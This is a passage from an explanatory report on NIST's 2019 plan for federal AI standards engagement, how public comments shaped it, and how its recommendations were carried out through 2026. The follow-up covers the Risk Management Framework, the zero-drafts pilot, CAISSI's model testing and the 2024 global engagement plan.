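Matusow made his argument about ethics at the workshop, but the July draft has neither the label "non-technical" nor the sentence about specialists. Both appeared in August, after his employer had made the argument in writing, so the written comment probably influenced the plan more than his speech did. The breakout groups had wanted ethical standards tied closely to technical ones. NIST reported "broad agreement" that ethics must factor into AI standards, said it was not clear how, and put ethical and technical standards in separate tables.

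Several requests from the written comments reappear in the plan, at least in part. OpenAI and the joint commenters had asked for testbeds, and NIST recommended them, but without the requested national facility or computing power. It also recommended benchmarks and research on managing risks, and it wanted ethicists on standards committees. Many people could have suggested these, but NIST clearly copied one sentence from the joint commenters, who had proposed that standards should help AI systems function in a "robust, secure and safe way throughout their life cycles". They had pointed out that the US government had already endorsed the idea in the OECD principles.

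The joint commenters had less success with a sentence in the draft that let the owners of AI systems decide which risks to accept. They wanted NIST to delete it because owners do not bear all of the harm. A manufacturer of self-driving cars, for instance, also puts other people at risk. NIST kept the sentence but included users along with owners and limited their choice to what "existing regulations and policies" allow, which does little to protect pedestrians where no regulation exists yet.

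The plan has no safety standard for the research stage, no mandatory audits, no norms on publishing dangerous results and no standard for forecasts, which OpenAI had proposed. NIST could not have required audits, and rules on publication differ considerably from technical standards. The lack of a safety standard for research is harder to explain, because the joint commenters' checklist for safe development could have been voluntary and Trump had asked about standards for developing AI as well as deploying it. NIST did endorse audit tools, both for all sectors and for particular ones, but gave none of them priority. SIIA (2019), a software trade association, had wanted priority for tools to audit systems that make consequential decisions, such as credit scoring and hiring.

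### Why NIST named no standards body

Trump had asked NIST to identify the standards developing organizations (SDOs) that agencies should seek to join, but the plan "intentionally does not single out any individual SDO for priority attention". NIST explained that federal policy lets each agency decide where to take part based on its own needs, and that AI is moving fast, with both old and new organizations continually starting projects.

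The point about policy is good, since the order required consistency with Circular A-119, and the FDA and the Department of Transportation need different committees. But NIST could have recommended SDOs and still left the decision to agencies. The point about speed is weaker. NIST had the same problem with its appendix of standards activities, and solved it by noting that any such list is current only as of the date it was compiled. That appendix covers ISO and IEC, IEEE, ASTM and five other bodies, and NIST told agencies to consider it when deciding where to get involved. It also told them to increase their participation in "targeted venues" without naming the venues. NIST may also have held back because SDOs compete with one another and it has to work with many of them, though it did not give this reason.

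As a compromise, the joint commenters had asked NIST to list the SDOs and standards behind each entry in its two tables. An agency concerned about safety could then have looked up who was writing safety standards, without NIST having to rank the organizations. NIST did not add the list, although it already had much of the information in an appendix arranged by organization rather than by subject. The final text adds an explanation for naming no SDO, so NIST had at least noticed the gap by then.

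### Reactions in 2019

NIST's *Public Comments* (2019) has 43 entries for the July draft, 28 of them from the last day of the comment period. Seven came from federal agencies, including the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. The FDA's arrived three days late. Some agency comments were minor, such as Ponikvar (2019), from the Department of Homeland Security, which mostly corrected wording and punctuation. A reviewer at the Transportation Security Administration asked whether the standards would cover "liability assignment", but NIST added nothing on liability.

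One of Day's colleagues at GSA wanted the government to consider leading on standards that would let general-purpose AI systems work with specialized ones, much as open standards connect services on the internet. ITI similarly asked for a separate interoperability row in the table of technical standards. NIST left the nine areas unchanged.

Most of the recorded reactions were favorable. SIIA called the draft "very useful and comprehensive". *Comment on NIST Plan for Federal Engagement in AI Standards Development*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, called it a "welcome step" and supported its call for research on trustworthiness. IBM commended NIST and was pleased to find many ideas that IBM "has long championed", so it was partly praising its own proposals. ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, summarized the final plan without judging it. A House committee later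 commended NIST for completing the plan, according to NIST's *A Report to Congress*.

VentureBeat's *NIST releases AI engagement plan in response to Trump executive order* (2019) quoted NIST's warning that standards written without enough American involvement could shut out American companies. ITI, which represented many of those companies, disliked this focus on competition. It wrote that nobody should see standardization as "a venue for achieving national advantage". NIST defined "leading" mostly in terms of leadership positions, but ITI argued that leadership shows in the ability to build consensus and get good standards adopted, which can't be measured by counting participants, submissions or positions.

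Aaronson's *The Trump administration's approach to artificial intelligence is not that smart*, published in the South China Morning Post that autumn, criticized American AI policy as a whole. She thought the administration was discouraging cooperation and foreign involvement when it should have been fostering international standards. This criticism only partly fits the plan. NIST wanted standards that work globally and do not block trade, but it proposed to share information only with "like-minded countries".

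## How the four recommendations were carried out

NIST wrote the plan, did much of the work that followed and reported on its own progress, so most of the evidence comes from NIST. The fullest account is *A Report to Congress*, dated March 1, 2022. A House committee had wanted the report within 180 days of the spending act for 2021, which became law in December 2020, so NIST was about eight months late. The report groups NIST's activities under the four recommendations but does not go through the 18 actions one by one or identify those that nobody had started.

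### Coordination among agencies

The White House subcommittee on machine learning and AI created the post of Standards Coordinator and chose Elham Tabassi, the NIST official who had opened the workshop, to fill it. Tabassi was to collect and share agencies' needs and plans, and to analyze whether standards in progress met them. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory also created the post of associate director for IT standardization to help run its AI standards work.

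In April 2021, 20 months after the plan, an AI Standards Coordination Working Group began under the Interagency Committee on Standards Policy, which advises the Secretary of Commerce on Circular A-119. NIST, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Science Foundation co-chaired the group in fiscal year 2023, according to NIST's list of such groups. The group helps agencies agree on positions on draft standards and encourages them to take part in standards development, but it cannot make an agency send anyone to a standards committee.

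Tabassi also drew up a questionnaire to find out how much agencies were doing. Nearly all of them considered AI relevant to their operations or missions, but NIST described their direct participation in AI standards as minimal. Some wanted to do more but lacked the resources, and neither the order nor the plan provided money. NIST did not report how many agencies answered or how many employees they had on committees.

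Several agencies said their needs were too varied to coordinate easily, which supports NIST's decision in 2019 to let each agency choose its own standards bodies. But they also named common needs, such as large data sets, risk management and shared contract language for buying AI. The contract language could matter a good deal because it would give vendors a commercial reason to follow standards, as the joint commenters had urged before the plan.

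Progress on careers was slower. In March 2022 agencies were still reviewing their options for the promotion path that the plan had recommended, and NIST was working with the Office of Personnel Management on a federal job category for AI. *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (NIST, 2024) still listed staff incentives and agencies' capacity to take part among its high-priority actions.

The coordinator's role continued after Tabassi, its first holder, left for Brookings, which announced the move in January 2025 (Brookings, 2025). NIST called itself the federal AI standards coordinator in 2022 and again in a 2025 fact sheet, but it is unclear whether a named official still holds the post.

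The working group also seems to have survived, under a different name. According to NIST's webinar slides, *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026), NIST was still using it for advice in March 2026. The current charter, *ICSP Coordination Working Group for Super Intelligence (SI) Standards (CWGSIS) Charter*, is on a web page that NIST created in January 2022 and updated on November 18, 2026. The group it describes has the same functions as the 2021 group, so the two are probably the same body. Its members must meet at least three times a year, and the charter expires after three years unless the parent committee renews it.

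The new name follows Executive Order 14434 of September 29, 2026, which NASA cites in an updated version of Friesen's *What is Super Intelligence?* (2024). Trump told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026). AI developers typically use that word for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. The change is awkward for standards writers because they need each term to have one agreed meaning, and the main international vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, defines "AI system".

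### Research on trustworthiness

NIST started research on explainability, bias, security, evaluation and users' trust in AI. By 2022 it had published reports on several of these subjects and held a series of workshops, beginning in August 2020, to seek agreement on key terms. The National Science Foundation launched a program of AI research institutes in October 2019, and one of its 2020 awards was for trustworthy AI in climate science. NIST had studied AI for years before the plan, so some of this research would probably have happened anyway.

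Congress then directed NIST, in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2021, to support standards for trustworthy AI, including standards for testing data and applications for bias. It also told NIST to develop a voluntary risk management framework with common definitions for aspects of trustworthiness. The act lists privacy and fairness among those aspects, although NIST had left both out of the final plan's lists.

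NIST released the resulting AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It is meant to help organizations consider trustworthiness when they design, develop, use and evaluate AI systems. Like the plan, it is voluntary, treats trustworthiness as a set of properties and came out of public consultation. Its audience is wider because any organization can use it to manage the risks of its own AI, while the plan is guidance for agencies on how to take part in writing standards.

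The sources do not establish that the plan led to the framework. NIST included the mandate for the framework in its progress report on the plan, but did not claim that the plan had led to it. In 2021 Federal News Network traced the framework to the recommendations of the National Security Commission on AI. Both accounts can be true, since Congress could have acted on the commission's advice. Trustworthiness was the framework's central concept, but that summer NIST wrote in a request for comments that defining it in "meaningful, actionable, and testable ways" remained a work in progress.

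The framework is not a standard, because no standards body agreed on it by consensus. To connect it with standards, NIST encourages committees to draw on it, and some published standards now refer to it. NIST also publishes "crosswalks", which match parts of the framework with parts of other documents, such as ISO/IEC 23894, the international standard on AI risk management. A company that follows one document can use a crosswalk to see how much of the other it has covered. In 2024 NIST called crosswalks helpful but considered international standards more efficient and durable, though typically much slower to produce.

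Research has not made every property ready for a standard. In 2024 NIST thought there was enough science to begin standardizing some methods of testing for bias. It put explainability in its lowest tier of readiness, because researchers had proposed many techniques but had not established how useful they were for particular purposes. Explainability was still in that tier in NIST's slides of March 2026, though it had been on NIST's lists of trustworthy properties since July 2019. NIST suggested that testing and transparency might bring some of the same benefits as explainability.

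### Public-private partnerships

By 2022 the National Science Foundation was funding research on fairness with Amazon, and its AI institutes had partners including Google, Intel and Accenture. NIST was working with companies on a shared vocabulary for attacks on machine learning systems. Most of these partnerships support research and would affect standards only later.

Testbeds and benchmarks took longer. The defense act allowed agencies to spend money on AI testbeds and on data sets for training and testing, but it did not guarantee new funding. In July 2026 Kelley reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that NIST would use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. Exclusive data helps because developers cannot train a model on test questions they have never seen. The platform resembles the shared tests that OpenAI and the joint commenters had requested in 2019.

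In 2024 NIST also founded a standing group of outside organizations, the AI Safety Institute Consortium. In 2026 it renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium, widened its focus to innovation and adoption, and invited new members. The consortium's six task groups deal with measurement and evaluation.

The most original project is the "zero drafts" pilot, which NIST launched in March 2025. People had repeatedly given NIST two pieces of advice that are hard to follow together: AI standards must come quickly, and they need input from many kinds of experts who do not normally sit on committees. NIST's answer is to gather the input itself before an SDO begins. It works in stages:

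1. NIST proposes topics and asks which ones matter most.
2. It publishes an outline for each topic it selects.
3. It uses the responses to write a full draft, then revises the draft after more comments.
4. It submits the result to an SDO as a proposal for a new standard.

The SDO can change or reject the text, so private bodies keep control of the standard. But whoever writes the first draft strongly influences what the committee discusses. Writing that draft is close to what the plan calls "leading", and it goes part of the way toward the open drafting process that the Center for Democracy & Technology wanted NIST to run in 2019.

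NIST proposed four topics and chose two. One draft covers what developers should publish about their models and data sets, much like the "model cards" and "datasheets" that the same group had described in its comment. The other is a general framework for testing and evaluating AI. NIST released the first full draft, on documentation, in July 2026 and took comments until September 16. The testing document was still an outline at the end of July. The pilot was meant to save time, but it took 16 months to produce one public draft, and the formal process at an SDO had yet to start. The pilot may still make the whole process faster if committees agree quickly.

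Standards are harder to time for AI agents, which carry out tasks with limited supervision. Some of the protocols that connect agents come from outside formal SDOs, and NIST works on some of these too, which fits the plan's advice to use several kinds of organizations. In May 2026, NIST researchers stressed industry engagement and practical evaluations as ways to speed up adoption, according to GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up*.

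### Testing the most advanced models

NIST set up the US AI Safety Institute to continue work that began with President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. In June 2025, NIST (2025) announced that it was transforming the institute under President Donald Trump's direction. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

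Despite its name, the center does less work on standards than NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. In March 2026 NIST described it mainly as an evaluator. It makes voluntary agreements with developers to test models before release, assesses foreign models and coordinates tests for cyber, chemical and biological risks. It contributes to standards indirectly, by working out how to measure what it tests for.

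The center is small and has been unstable. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. The government hired and fired one director within days in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear political interference with the center's findings, while others think closer ties to the White House could bring it more prominence and money.

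According to the story, the center has also stopped publishing its research. Congress had asked in August why reports on the safety of particular AI systems no longer appeared. But the center has not stopped publishing altogether. On November 24, it requested comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft on measuring how much AI helps people do things they otherwise could not. A company writing a standard can use this guidance, but it doesn't give buyers the test results they need to know whether a model is safe.

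The White House may also let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards. The director of national intelligence may allow this under the plan for a new task force, as Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. The task force is meant to carry out the Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement between the White House and six leading developers. Such an organization would be a considerable departure from the 2019 approach. If the developers kept it to themselves, it would fail Circular A-119's tests of openness and balance, and agencies would have no duty under the 1995 act to prefer its standards.

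### International engagement

In its 2022 report, NIST listed a good deal of diplomacy under the fourth recommendation. The United States had become a founding member of the Global Partnership on AI, which had 25 members by then, and had begun a dialogue on AI research with the United Kingdom. NIST had helped the State Department write a plan for working with allies on AI standards. It also listed American support for the OECD principles on AI, though the OECD had adopted them in May 2019, three months before the plan.

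The plan had recommended tracking other countries' strategies. The most detailed work on this began more than two and a half years later. In March 2022 NIST was about to start a year-long study of China's role in standards bodies over the previous decade, including which leadership positions it held and how valuable its participation was. Examining both was sensible, since ITI had warned in 2019 against judging leadership by counting positions alone.

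In July 2024, NIST published a second plan, NIST AI 100-5, for global engagement on AI standards. Biden had ordered the Secretary of Commerce to prepare it. NIST wrote that it "expands on the priorities" of the 2019 plan, but the two differ in several ways.

| | 2019 plan | 2024 global plan |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Trump's Executive Order 13859 | Biden's Executive Order 14110 |
| Audience | Federal agencies | Everyone in the US with a stake in AI standards, with separate actions for agencies |
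| Subjects | Nine areas, unranked | Three tiers, ranked by need and readiness |
| Foreign partners | Information sharing with "like-minded" countries | Broad participation, including poorer countries |
| Follow-up | No deadlines for its actions | NIST to report to the president within 180 days |

The biggest improvement is that NIST sorted subjects into tiers. For each subject, it asked whether people clearly needed a standard, whether international work would make the standard better, whether speed mattered and whether the science was good enough. NIST put subjects that did well on all four, such as terminology, security and some methods of testing, in the top tier. It put measuring the energy use of AI models in the middle tier, because people wanted a standard but researchers had not settled on a method.

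NIST also split some subjects according to how ready their parts were for standards. It thought that recording a digital file's origin in its metadata might be ready for a standard, while watermarks needed more study. Five years later and under a different president, NIST had supplied something much closer to the list of priority needs that Trump requested in 2019.

NIST also emphasized human rights in the global plan and recommended translating documents and paying for training so that people from poorer countries could take part. It admitted that research on whether standards work consisted mostly of individual examples, and wanted better estimates of how well AI standards work.

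The progress report to the president was due in late January 2025, just after Trump returned to office. Trump soon ordered officials to end his predecessor's measures to regulate advanced AI, as Klare (2026) recounted in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The global plan remained in place, and NIST issued a new version that April. *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts, 2025) described the changes as "minor editorial updates". NIST was still using the three tiers in March 2026.

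The stated purpose of American engagement has changed more than the technical priorities. In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the State and Commerce departments to use standards bodies to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence". This wording is closer to Trump's 2019 order than to Biden's. NIST still describes government agencies as one set of participants among many.

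NIST appears to be more active in those committees. The joint ISO and IEC committee on AI had published only three documents by the time of the plan. By March 2026 it had dozens of standards published or in progress, and NIST listed contributions to 15 projects, nearly all in that committee. These projects include standards on reliability, the testing of AI and the risks of generative systems. NIST supplies the editor for one of them, a common format for reporting AI incidents, which counts as "leading" under the 2019 plan. The list covers only NIST's work, so it does not show whether other agencies have moved beyond the minimal participation they reported in Tabassi's questionnaire.
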